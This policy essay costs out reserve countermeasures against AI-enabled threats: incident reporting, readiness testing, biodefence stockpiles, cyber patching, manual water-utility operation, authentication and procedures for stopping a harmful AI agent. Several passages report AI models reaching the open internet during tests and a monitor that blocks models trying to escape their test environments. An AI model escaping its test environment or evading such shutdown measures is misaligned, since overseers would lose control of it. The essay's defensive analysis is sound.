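Australia already requires many companies to report a ransom payment to hackers within 72 hours, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), but its rules for reporting AI incidents are still only planned. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. The government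 intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Few countries are further ahead. The World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed, or at most seven.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, because they don't have to report what they never find. Looking also takes effort, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* shows. The search it describes found four cases in which a model being tested had reached the open internet. A reporting law should therefore also require developers to monitor their own tests. Governments need a contact point staffed day and night and a fixed number of hours for passing a report on.

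### Fixed triggers or judgement

The decision to activate a countermeasure can follow a fixed rule, such as "activate once fraud losses pass $50 million a month", or officials can judge each case. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies a method from aviation and other dangerous industries that lists four ways a response can go wrong: nobody gives the order, the order does harm, it comes at the wrong time or out of sequence, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. Fixed rules mainly prevent missing and late orders, while officials judging each case are better at avoiding needless orders and deciding when to stop.

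A fixed trigger is worth having when

λ·L·d > φ·F

where λ is the yearly chance of the threat, L the monthly loss, d the months the trigger saves compared with a committee, φ the number of false alarms a year, and F the cost of each. If the voice fraud has a 5% chance of arriving each year and the trigger saves a month, the left side is $10 million a year. Suppose each false alarm makes the banks spend $100 million installing a detector they don't need. The trigger then pays only if it goes off wrongly less than once in ten years. If a false alarm merely calls in the engineers and starts the final tests, at a cost of $500,000, the banks could put up with twenty a year.

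The early steps should therefore be automatic, and the expensive ones should need a person's approval. Anthropic's search illustrates how little false alarms cost at the detection stage. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one transcript in 100,000. In 481 million transcripts, it would raise about 4,800 false alarms to find four real cases. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each, checking them all takes 800 hours, or about $100,000 of staff time. Anthropic has since added a program that monitors tests as they run. When a model tries to escape its test environment, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A false alarm there ends one test run, whereas the same rule applied to a hospital's computers could shut down an emergency department.

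People can also evade a fixed trigger by staying just below it. A fraudster who knows that the power takes effect at $50 million a month can stop at $45 million. Officials should therefore be able to activate a reserve countermeasure below the threshold, provided they give their reasons.

### Why dormant systems fail unseen

When a shelved fraud filter breaks, nobody notices, because the bank isn't using it every day. A password expires, the engineer who knew the system leaves, or a maintenance contract lapses, as it did for the ventilators in the American stockpile. The fault stays hidden until an emergency unless someone runs a readiness test, a trial activation that shows whether the reserve still works.

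Suppose hidden faults arise at random at a rate of f a year, and the owner tests every τ years and repairs at once whatever the test finds. The chance that the reserve is broken t years after a test is 1 − e^(−ft). Averaging this over the interval gives the share of time the reserve is unready:

1 − (1 − e^(−fτ))/(fτ)

When fτ is small, this is close to fτ/2, since a fault typically arises about halfway between two tests. At a rate of 20% a year, annual tests leave the reserve unready about 9% of the time and five-yearly tests about 37%. (The shortcut gives 10% and 50%, so it is no use for long intervals.)

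More frequent tests cost more. If a test costs c and a working reserve would prevent an expected B of losses a year, the owner wants to minimise c/τ + B·f·τ/2. The best interval is

τ = √(2c/(B·f))

By the earlier figures, the voice detector prevents an expected $63 million a year in losses if the threat has a 5% chance of occurring each year. With f at 20% and a test that costs $1 million, the best interval between tests is about five months. Tests and unreadiness together then cost about $5 million a year, compared with $7 million for annual tests and $23 million for tests every five years. The best interval grows with the square root of the test's cost, so a test that costs four times as much should happen half as often. A $20 million trial in working banks would make sense slightly more often than every two years.

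The formula understates unreadiness because it assumes that the owner repairs faults immediately and that tests find every fault. If the owner tests every year but takes another year to fix each fault, unreadiness rises from 9% to 23%. If tests catch only four fifths of the faults, the rest build up at 4% a year, and after ten years there is a 33% chance that the reserve has a fault the tests cannot detect. The small trial batches at the CIADM vaccine plants were incomplete tests of this kind.

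### What exercises have found

Pandemic exercises found serious faults before Covid-19, and governments left many of them in place. In October 2016, about 950 people from Britain's government and health service worked through a simulated influenza pandemic over three days in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The official Covid-19 inquiry later heard that the government had finished implementing fewer than half of the 22 lessons by June 2020. In the United States, the 2019 exercise Crimson Contagion found confusion over which federal agency was in charge and too few medical supplies. Its draft report is dated October 2019, which left almost no time to act on it before Covid-19.

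The best-documented government exercises with an AI scenario slightly predate the current models. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two exercises in which officials and companies talked through an AI security incident. These led to a playbook for sharing information, which the agency published in January 2025. The playbook counts as a fix, but the sharing is voluntary. Governments have published little about AI exercises in 2025 and 2026, and even less about what they fixed as a result.

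The Medicare breach was in effect an unplanned readiness test. The response was slow, even though the Australian National Audit Office had reported that 82% of the government bodies it covers rated themselves as having an incident response plan. Services Australia had also agreed to ten recommendations from the same audit, which examined how agencies manage cyber incidents. One unannounced test email to the agency's own inbox would have exposed the slow response for almost nothing. It is hard to judge from outside whether the government has fixed the faults, because it published the review's recommendations without the findings.

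Tests like that email are the best place to start, because they are cheap enough to repeat every month and cover the steps that were slowest in 2026. Discussion exercises help test the decision step, since they show whether two ministers each think the other is in charge. Start-up and delivery need a real trial, in which a bank switches some of its customers to the shelved detector for a day. A paper analysis can find some faults before anyone pays for a trial. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

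### Does a reserve weaken the case for prevention?

Critics of reserves argue that an untested reserve is worse than none, because it reassures ministers and companies, who then spend less on preventing the threat, and it fails when they need it.

The voice detector example shows roughly how much complacency would cancel the benefit of a reserve. Without a reserve, an attack costs $2.5 billion, including the detector that the banks end up installing. With a prototype that has a 70% chance of working, the expected cost is $1.24 billion, so complacency would have to double the number of attacks to cancel the benefit. But if the prototype has decayed unnoticed until its chance of working is below 12%, as in the earlier example without updates, the expected cost is about $2.3 billion, and a 9% rise in attacks is enough. The critics are right about neglected reserves, but their argument is much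 weaker for tested ones.

Reserves are still worth keeping because prevention also fails. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents. He also cites a survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Responding to an incident can also improve prevention. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI tightened its network restrictions and monitoring, and Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

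The danger is greatest when someone cites a reserve to justify a risk, such as when a developer wants to release a model that helps with voice cloning and points to a shelved detector. A regulator should give no credit for that detector unless it has passed a trial within its test interval. The regulator should also publish the date of the last trial, how long each step took and whether the owner has repaired the faults, so that ministers are less likely to be reassured by a detector that failed and still doesn't work. Technical details that would help an attacker can stay secret.

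## Reserves against AI-assisted biological attacks

AI could let more people attempt a biological attack and help them make agents that differ from anything in nature. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards offer less protection on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can remove the safeguards with further training, and that nobody can recall a model after its release.

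There is less evidence on new agents. The Slovak news report *OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní* (Teraz.sk, 2026) says scientists have confirmed that AI can design a virus that does not exist in nature. The best-known examples infect bacteria, not people. Gavi's opinion article *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons* argues that AI-enabled gene editing has radically lowered the barrier to engineered weapons. This may overstate the change, because turning a design into a working agent still takes laboratory skill, much of it tacit.

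Nobody has a reliable estimate of λ for AI-assisted biological attacks. CEPI's *Disease X* puts the chance of a natural pandemic similar to Covid-19 at about 1 in 50 each year. Most reserves against an attack would also help in a natural pandemic, so the estimates below use 2% a year and treat the risk of an attack as an unknown addition to that figure.

### Measures that have to be running already

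Screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences has to be running before an attacker places an order, and it needs constant updates. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that some screening programs missed AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

Routine surveillance can't be held in reserve either. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or nasal swabs, so it can find an agent that nobody was looking for. If infections double every five days, a network that detects an outbreak ten days sooner lets the response start with a quarter as many infections. A network that starts sampling only after doctors report a strange illness loses most of this benefit. If each permanent site cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), thirty sites would cost $30 million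 a year.

A government can hold extra laboratory capacity in reserve to track how the agent changes and check whether stored drugs still match it. It also needs analysts. In September 2026 CEPI awarded $3.9 million to three projects that turn data on the Bundibugyo outbreak, including genetic data, into forecasts. By then the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed more than 7,200 cases, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026). With a contract signed in advance, that work could have started four months earlier.

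### Respirators and germicidal light

A reusable respirator has a rubber or silicone facepiece with replaceable filters, and one can last a worker through an epidemic. If a respirator with spare filters costs $40 and keeps for ten years, a country could stock one for each of ten million essential workers for $400 million and renew the stock for $40 million a year. Six months of disposable masks for the same workers, at one a shift and 50 cents each, would cost $600 million and take up far more warehouse space. If the masks kept for five years, renewing them would cost $120 million a year.

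Fitting the respirators takes the most time. A tester needs about 20 minutes to check that a respirator seals against a worker's face, so testing ten million workers would take 3.3 million hours. If 5,000 testers started on the day of an attack and worked eight hours a day, they would finish in 12 weeks. Preparing the reserve should therefore include fit-testing workers in advance and storing the respirators at their workplaces. At $30 an hour, the first round of tests would cost $100 million. American workplaces must repeat the test every year, but workers covered by the reserve could be retested every five years if some poor fits are acceptable.

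Including $10 million for storage, the holding cost is about $70 million a year. By the earlier formula for comparing shelving with waiting, with a 2% yearly chance of an emergency, the reserve is worth having if it prevents $5.3 billion of losses per emergency. That is about $530 per worker, or a few days' pay. With a 0.2% yearly chance, the threshold rises to about $4,800 per worker, which losses in a severe pandemic could still exceed.

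Germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates microbes in the air. Older lamps can injure eyes and skin, so they shine above people's heads. Newer "far-UVC" lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, so they can light the whole room. In a 2022 experiment, Ewan Eadie and colleagues found that these lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%. Results from ordinary buildings are weaker. A randomised trial of germicidal lamps in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no significant fall in respiratory infections on its main measure, though a secondary analysis suggested about 12% fewer. The lamps were in shared areas, so residents could still infect one another elsewhere.

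Suppose a government wants 200,000 lamps in hospitals, stations and other crowded buildings, at $1,500 each including installation. If they last ten years and inspections cost $5 million a year, holding them costs $35 million a year. If the lamps are kept in a warehouse and each takes two hours to install, a thousand electricians need seven weeks to install them all. Lamps that are already installed only have to be switched on, and running them costs little beyond electricity and earlier replacement. It therefore makes more sense to leave them on, which exposes faults and may prevent some ordinary infections, and to hold in reserve the factory capacity to make many more.

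### Antivirals and antibodies

Two antiviral drugs for Covid-19 came from compounds that companies had stopped developing at different stages. Ebola patients had already received Gilead's remdesivir in a Congolese trial, where it did worse than antibodies, but the trial provided data on its safety in people. Covid-19 trials of remdesivir began in February 2020, and the FDA authorised it on 1 May, 16 weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Pfizer had designed a compound against the related SARS virus in 2003 and shelved it before any human trial. Its chemists used that compound as the starting point for the pill Paxlovid, which the FDA authorised in December 2021, 23 months after the sequence was published.

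Paxlovid was a better drug than remdesivir. It cut hospital admissions and deaths by 89% in a trial of unvaccinated, high-risk patients, whereas remdesivir mainly shortened hospital patients' recovery. Still, having human safety data evidently saves a lot of time, so it makes sense to take a broad antiviral through the first human trials and then shelve it with a written production process and a supplier for the ingredients. Maintaining this might cost $5 million a year per drug, though that figure is a guess.

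A broad-spectrum antiviral usually targets a part that many related viruses share. An attacker might choose a virus that lacks that part or resists the drug. Holding drugs with different targets reduces this risk. If each of two drugs has a 40% chance of failing against an unknown virus, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 16%.

Antibodies work as soon as a patient receives them, so they are useful for people who can't wait for a vaccine. Eli Lilly's first Covid-19 antibody came from the blood of a recovered patient. Its scientists received the sample in late February 2020, the first volunteer received a dose about three months later, and the FDA authorised the antibody in November. Five months later, in April 2021, the FDA withdrew permission to use it alone because the virus had naturally evolved variants that resisted it. Someone designing a pathogen to resist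 an antibody might succeed before the first patient receives a dose.

The United States paid $1,250 a dose for that antibody. At the same price, a million doses with a five-year life would cost $250 million a year to renew, more than three times as much as respirators for ten million workers. It is better to store the cells that produce the antibody, keep the production process ready, and stockpile doses only for a few well-known threats. Antibodies that attach to several sites at once should be harder for a pathogen to escape. BioWorld reported in March 2025 that AstraZeneca and CEPI were developing such antibodies against influenza.

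### Vaccine designs for engineered viruses

CEPI's strategy for 2027 to 2031 includes preparing for "AI-generated pathogens". It extends the prototype-pathogen approach by stopping work at different stages for different viruses within each family. Researchers collect genetic sequences and design software for the whole family. For some of its viruses, they also use AI to design the part of the vaccine that trains the immune system, and test it in the laboratory. They turn a few of those designs into vaccines for animal and human trials. CEPI plans to build this knowledge for nine families and take four new vaccines to at least Phase 1. It also wants to have vaccine candidates against Nipah, MERS and Rift Valley fever in Phase 2a and to hold doses of them in reserve.

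A current CEPI exercise on H5N1 bird flu tests part of this chain. A Houston institute designs a broad vaccine component with AI, and the Serum Institute of India makes vaccines from both that design and the natural one. British government laboratories then check the vaccines' potency and test them in ferrets. The ferrets are exposed only to a natural virus, so success would not show that the vaccine protects against an engineered one.

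Vaccines that protect against many related viruses at once offer another defence. The Oxford Vaccine Group and its partners have up to $26.7 million to develop vaccines against several filoviruses, including ones nobody has discovered yet. No broad vaccine exists yet for relatives of the Covid-19 virus, but CEPI's modelling suggests that one for people at high risk could cut deaths by up to 53% before a tailored vaccine is ready.

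Engineered agents reduce the value of tailored medicine even when every product works as designed, because an attacker can choose what to use. CEPI says its nine families make up about three quarters of those that experts consider most dangerous, which implies about twelve in all. If nature picks a family at random, the designs are relevant 75% of the time. Now suppose an attacker can work with any three of the twelve and knows which ones have vaccine designs. He has to use a covered family only if all three are covered, and the chance of that is

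(9 × 8 × 7) / (12 × 11 × 10) = 38%

The figure would be 9% with six families covered and 100% with all twelve, so the last few families add much more protection against a well-informed attacker than the first few. The calculation assumes that all families are equally easy to use and equally harmful, which they are not. Developers would also still have to turn a relevant design into a vaccine in time.

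### The six candidates compared

The holding costs below are rough, and the activation times for medicines come from natural outbreaks.

| Reserve | Stage now | Sensible stopping point | Holding cost per year | Activation time | What reduces its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | On sale | Fitted and stored at workplaces | $70 million for ten million workers | Hours; 12 weeks if fitting starts after the attack | An agent that doesn't spread through air |
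| Germicidal light | On sale, with mixed results in buildings | Installed in crowded rooms, with spare factory capacity | $35 million for 200,000 lamps | Minutes; 7 weeks if installation comes after the attack | Spread at home or by other routes |
| Broad antivirals | A few licensed, most in early research | First human trials done, supplier ready | $5 million per drug | 4 months for remdesivir | A virus the drug doesn't affect |
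| Antibodies | Licensed against a few viruses | Producing cells stored, process ready | Low without doses; $250 million with a million doses | 8 months for Lilly's, from the blood sample | A change where the antibody attaches |
| Sequencing | In use at a limited number of sites | Permanent sites, with extra laboratories on contract | $30 million for 30 sites | None for permanent sites; days for extra laboratories | An outbreak that starts far from any site |
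| Vaccine designs | Early designs to human trials, depending on the family | Phase 1 for one or more vaccines per family, factory kept warm | About $11 million per family, plus factory fees | 6 months for Bundibugyo | A virus from an uncovered family, or a heavily altered one |

The $11 million is the earlier figure for American prototype research. The six-month figure is for a vaccine that had not reached Phase 1, so activation from the suggested stopping point should take less time.

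### Does physical protection make tailored medicine unnecessary?

Respirators and lamps work even when no one has identified the agent, so an attacker gains little by redesigning a virus that still spreads through the air. This is a strong reason to buy them first. Some advocates go further and claim that physical protection is a better choice than tailored medicine whatever the threat turns out to be.

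To test the claim, suppose each infected person infects three others. American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted half-mask respirator cuts what the wearer breathes in by 90%, and suppose the risk of infection falls as much. People take their respirators off at home and at meals, so suppose that 60% of infections would happen in places where everyone wears one. Each infected person then infects

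3 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 1.38 others

With respirators, the epidemic still grows, but far more slowly. Starting from 100 infections, the sixth round of transmission would produce about 73,000 new infections without respirators and about 700 with them. If only half the people wear them, it would produce about 11,000. These numbers assume that everyone has a respirator, not just essential workers, and that people start wearing them on the first day.

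A vaccine that made 35% of people immune would not stop this epidemic on its own, since each case would still lead to 1.95 others. If everyone also wore respirators, each case would lead to 0.9 others, and the epidemic would shrink. Respirators give developers the months they need to make a vaccine, which eventually lets people stop wearing respirators.

Physical protection is the best purchase against an unknown airborne agent, especially for nurses and power-station staff, but it isn't better than medicine against every threat. Bundibugyo virus spreads mainly through contact with body fluids, so masks for the public would have done little in Ituri. If an attacker releases anthrax and nobody notices until people fall ill, those who have already breathed it in need antibiotics.

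### Money for AI-enabled biological risks

In February 2026, CEPI launched an appeal for $2.5 billion. It needs $3.6 billion to deliver its new strategy and already had $1.1 billion, mostly carried over from earlier funding (Ravelo, 2026, *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*). In September, Norway pledged $106 million and the United Kingdom up to $134 million (CEPI, 2026). Ethiopia promised to continue its support, but the other two pledges account for the whole $240 million that CEPI reported, which is just under 10% of its target.

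The pledges support the strategy as a whole, which includes no separate figure for AI-generated pathogens. Part of any work on these pathogens will go into limiting the risk that CEPI itself adds. CEPI is building an AI system that predicts how viruses might mutate and designs vaccine components, and it says it has included safeguards against misuse from the outset. The influenza family is still outside the planned scope, although CEPI considers it a strong candidate if it gets more money. Other funders, including the EU, already pay for influenza vaccines.

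More money has gone to using AI for defence. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a British non-profit that will work on early detection and faster development of medicines and vaccines. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more in computing and model credits, model access and technical support. OpenAI had already opened its biology model to vetted defenders in May, under a programme it describes in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

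Credits may speed up the design of an antiviral, but they can't pay for respirators or for keeping a factory on standby. At a World Health Summit panel in October, health officials and drug executives urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as national security spending (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). Defence budgets are larger, and they already pay for equipment that may never be used. The £100 million that Britain is putting into the new lab would buy respirators for about 2.7 million workers, at $50 each including the first fit test.

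## Reserves against AI-enabled cyberattacks, impersonation and runaway agents

Digital countermeasures are cheap to copy, but attackers' methods and the systems that need protection change within months, so most of the cost of holding the countermeasures in reserve comes from updating them.

On 7 April 2026 the federal environmental regulator, EPA (2026), and three other agencies warned American water utilities that hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. By 22 July the FBI (2026) and its partners had published a new list of the digital traces the attackers leave.

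Copying such a list is free, but someone at each utility has to install it and check for matches. Suppose analysts spend $200,000 on each update, and a technician at each of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems spends two hours on it at $125 an hour. The local work costs $12.5 million, more than sixty times as much as the analysis. At one update every 106 days, the interval in 2026, the local work costs about $43 million a year. Installing updates automatically would save most of that money, but a mistake in one update could then reach every utility.

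### Patches, backups and strong models

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and waited two hours, only about 85,000 would have failed.

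An urgent patch needs a release channel that starts with a small group of machines, stops automatically if they fail, and can restore the previous version. Software companies keep such channels working by using them for ordinary updates, at little extra cost. They should also agree in advance who may shorten the wait before wider release when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and by how much. Activation then takes hours. The channel becomes less effective when owners add machines without registering them, because those machines never receive the patch.

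If a patch comes too late, the owner has to rebuild from a backup. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped the shipping company Maersk's computers. All the copies of the directory that controls who may log in were on the same network, so the malware wiped every one except a copy in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline. With that copy, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

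A recovery image should therefore stay offline, and its owner should replace it about once a month to include new security fixes. Software can build the image automatically. If a technician paid $1,000 a day spends one day a month restoring a machine from it, upkeep costs each organisation $12,000 a year.

Defenders can use strong AI models to find software flaws before attackers do, but only until attackers have comparable models. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the American frontier. They expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that, according to most assessments, China either has such capabilities already or will have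 them in slightly less than a year. Defenders who haven't yet searched their software for flaws therefore have little time left to find them first.

Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws a month in widely used software and its maintainers can fix 300. After eight months, 5,600 known flaws remain, and by then attackers can find them too. AI can write many of the patches, but someone still has to test and install them. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10% of the time. It also acknowledges that the strongest results for AI-enabled defence come from pilots and controlled settings.

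Fist and colleagues propose Operation Patchlight, a three-year national programme to give AI security tools and free computing to defenders of critical infrastructure. CSIS also wants money and technical help for open-source projects, small firms and local utilities, which it expects would otherwise fall behind. Under both proposals, defenders would start using strong models immediately, giving them practice that a contract for emergency access alone would not.

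### Running a water system by hand

Water utilities have to keep water flowing while technicians repair their computers. In July 2026 attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the American water sector, in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026) explains that many controllers were connected directly to cellular modems with no firewall. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found that the attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and altered network addresses to cut the controllers off. An attack this simple doesn't need AI, but AI agents could carry it out against many more utilities at once.

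In Braham, Minnesota, staff noticed a malfunctioning well, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Residents never lost water, because the tower usually holds two days' supply. Plymouth, also in Minnesota, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, took them off the cellular network and ran them manually.

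Other places flooded or lost water pressure. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says the severity of the effects depended partly on the ability to switch to manual operation. CISA reported no significant disruption, so July's attacks were only a mild test of manual operation.

This example uses an invented water utility that supplies 40,000 people from 20 remote sites and has two days of water in its towers. At hour zero, attackers lock the operators out of every controller, the pumps stop, and a federal warning about the same attack goes out.

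| Step | Prepared utility | Unprepared utility |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the warning and checks a site | 30 minutes | 24 hours |
| A person with the authority decides to disconnect | 10 minutes | 4 hours |
| Staff find and disconnect every modem | 20 minutes | 12 hours |
| Crews reach the sites and run the pumps by hand | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Technicians save the evidence, reload the controllers and change the passwords | 5 hours | 80 hours |
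| Engineers check the pumps and the water, then reconnect | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Total | 12 hours | 6 days |

The prepared utility has a phone that someone always answers, written permission for the shift supervisor to disconnect, and a list of its modems. The list is easy to get wrong because, as CISA warns, vendors and contractors may have installed modems that nobody recorded. The utility also keeps offline copies of each controller's program, so three technicians need only 45 minutes per site to restore them. The unprepared utility has no copies, so two contractors spend eight hours per site rewriting the programs. Its 24-hour delay is realistic, since WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* relayed CISA's alert to the industry a day after it came out.

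At the prepared utility, crews are running the pumps by hand after three hours, and residents notice nothing. The other utility's towers run dry at hour 48, four hours before its crews take over. Untreated groundwater can seep into pipes that have lost pressure, so the utility has to tell everyone to boil their water. Laboratory tests for bacteria take about a day, and better software wouldn't shorten them.

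Manual operation also wears people out. If each site needs three one-hour visits a day, the crews work 60 hours a day, which takes seven or eight people. The prepared utility has to keep this up for nine hours, and the unprepared one for almost four days.

Suppose the preparation costs $30,000 a year: $8,000 for eight days of a technician's time to copy programs and check for modems, $10,000 for two half-day drills with ten staff, and $12,000 for spare parts and the phone line. If the preparation prevents a two-day boil-water notice that costs each resident $20 a day, it saves $1.6 million per attack and is worth its cost when the yearly chance of attack exceeds 1.9%. In July 2026 attackers targeted about 0.2% of American water systems, assuming each case was a different utility. At that monthly rate, the yearly chance would be 2.4%. The full package is only just worth its cost for an average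 utility, but clearly worth it for one whose controllers are on the internet. The drills would also help in a power cut.

Removing systems' exposure to the internet is cheaper. Algonac, Michigan, approved an $8,850 upgrade after attackers reached the modems at its water plant (Topping, *Algonac, Michigan, water plant hit in cyberattack on cellular modems*, 2026). The EPA had advised utilities in the spring to limit their controllers' exposure to the internet (Virginia Department of Health, *Alert from EPA*, 2026), but July's attackers still found more than 100 exposed systems.

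Small water utilities may need hands-on help more than another warning. CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article by three security experts, calls for such help. At eight days per utility, one travelling technician could serve about 27 a year. Covering all 50,000 would take some 1,850 technicians and $460 million a year, so it makes sense to start with utilities that have controllers online.

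### Proving who is speaking

Authentication stays useful for longer than detectors of forged voices and video, because it works however good the forgery is. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with forged versions of his colleagues. A rule requiring staff to confirm each payment order by phoning the person who gave it, on a number already on file, would probably have prevented the loss.

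If a company makes 1,000 large payments a year and each check takes ten minutes at $125 an hour, the rule costs about $21,000 a year. It would pay for itself if it prevented one $25 million fraud every 1,200 years. The rule needs no activation, and it becomes less effective only if the phone numbers on file go out of date or staff start skipping the call.

Provenance standards do something similar for recordings. Under C2PA, the best-known one, a camera or publisher attaches a digital signature that shows where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Most genuine recordings still lack a signature, so a missing one is little evidence of forgery. Suppose 10% of the videos that appear to show politicians are forged, and forgers can't sign theirs. If 5% of the genuine videos are signed, an unsigned video has a 10.5% chance of being forged. If 95% are signed, the chance rises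 to 69%.

Nobody can make that change in the week before an election, but one institution can get much of the benefit alone. If a finance ministry signs every video it publishes and keeps the originals on its own website, journalists can treat an unsigned video as suspect from the first day. They still have to check the website, because social networks often strip the signature when they compress a video. Upkeep consists mainly of protecting and replacing the signing keys.

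Public alerts are better held in reserve, since people would soon ignore daily ones. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent residents a phone alert about an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had no message prepared for a false alarm. The governor, David Ige, knew within minutes that the alert was wrong, but later said he hadn't known the login he needed to post a correction on Twitter.

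A government could write alerts in advance to correct the most likely forgeries, such as a fake order to evacuate or a fake announcement that voting has moved. If two people spend a month writing the alerts and agreeing on the wording with broadcasters and phone companies, at $250,000 per person per year, development costs about $42,000. Revisions and drills would take one person another month each year, which costs about $21,000. Activation takes minutes if the officer on duty is authorized to send the alert.

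Ministers shouldn't have that power during an election, because they could dismiss a genuine but embarrassing recording as fake. An independent election authority should decide. It could also settle in advance what happens if a forgery misleads many voters. Bernardi and colleagues suggest transparent investigations and, in extreme cases, a new vote.

### Stopping an AI agent

To stop an AI agent that is doing harm, someone has to reach the right people, cancel the agent's access, suspend the computers it runs on and save the evidence.

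Contact lists go out of date quickly. If a quarter of the people on a list change jobs each year and an incident needs five of them, the chance that all five entries are still right after a year is 24%. It is better to list duty desks that are always staffed. Staffing one takes about five people, or $1.25 million a year, so most organisations should share a desk with an existing cybersecurity centre.

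An agent uses credentials (passwords and digital keys) to send email, spend money and rent computers. Its owner needs a current list of those credentials and a named person authorized to cancel them all. Credentials that expire every hour unless the owner renews them are safer, because they stop working even if nobody notices the problem. However, legitimate agents also stop if the renewal system fails.

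If the agent has moved to rented machines, only the cloud provider can act quickly. An agreement with each large provider should state who may ask for a suspension, what evidence they need, how fast the provider will respond and how a customer can appeal. The provider should first freeze the machine, which cuts it off from the network but keeps its memory and files. By the earlier rule for blocking a model, if a wrongful freeze costs $10,000 and a harmful agent left running costs $1 million, freezing is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 1%. But at that threshold, about 99 of every 100 frozen customers have done nothing wrong, and the provider takes the blame for freezes that benefit others. The agreement should therefore say who compensates wrongly frozen customers.

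A suspension can't stop someone from running an open-weight model on their own computer, and Özcan and colleagues point out that licence terms against misuse are hard to enforce. Against attacks that use such models, the owners of the targeted systems have to rely on their own defences.

Organisations have to keep logs before they know they will need them. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened, by which time an agency that kept its logs for only 30 days would have deleted those from the day of the breach. An organisation that produces 50 gigabytes of logs a day could keep a year's worth for about $4,400 a year, at two cents per gigabyte per month. It should store a copy of the logs where neither the agent nor the administrators of the affected system can change it.

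A playbook puts these steps in order and names who may take them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends separate playbooks for developers, companies that use AI, and regulators. A developer's playbook, for example, would cover when to withdraw customers' access or return to an earlier model version known to be safe.

They also tested how experts rate such work against other AI security projects. They interviewed five experts to help draw up a preliminary list of 60 projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and scored each project's importance. Seven others then estimated the effort, and the researchers counted existing efforts. They calculated

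cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Effort includes difficulty and coordination as well as money. Playbooks came third on the published list of the most cost-effective priorities. Their raw score was fourth, but the list leaves out security audits, which the researchers counted among the most important projects instead. Playbooks scored only 11.5 for importance on a scale from −10 to 100, the second lowest of the 20 projects with published scores.

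One enthusiastic rater can decide such a result, because ratings of 3, 4 and 5 counted as 1, 10 and 100. Twelve ratings made up of one 5, three 4s and eight 3s average exactly 11.5. Without the 5, the average would be about 3.5 and the cost-effectiveness score would fall from 1.0 to 0.3, below everything in the top ten. The ranking is decent evidence that experts consider playbooks easy to produce, but it doesn't show that playbooks work.

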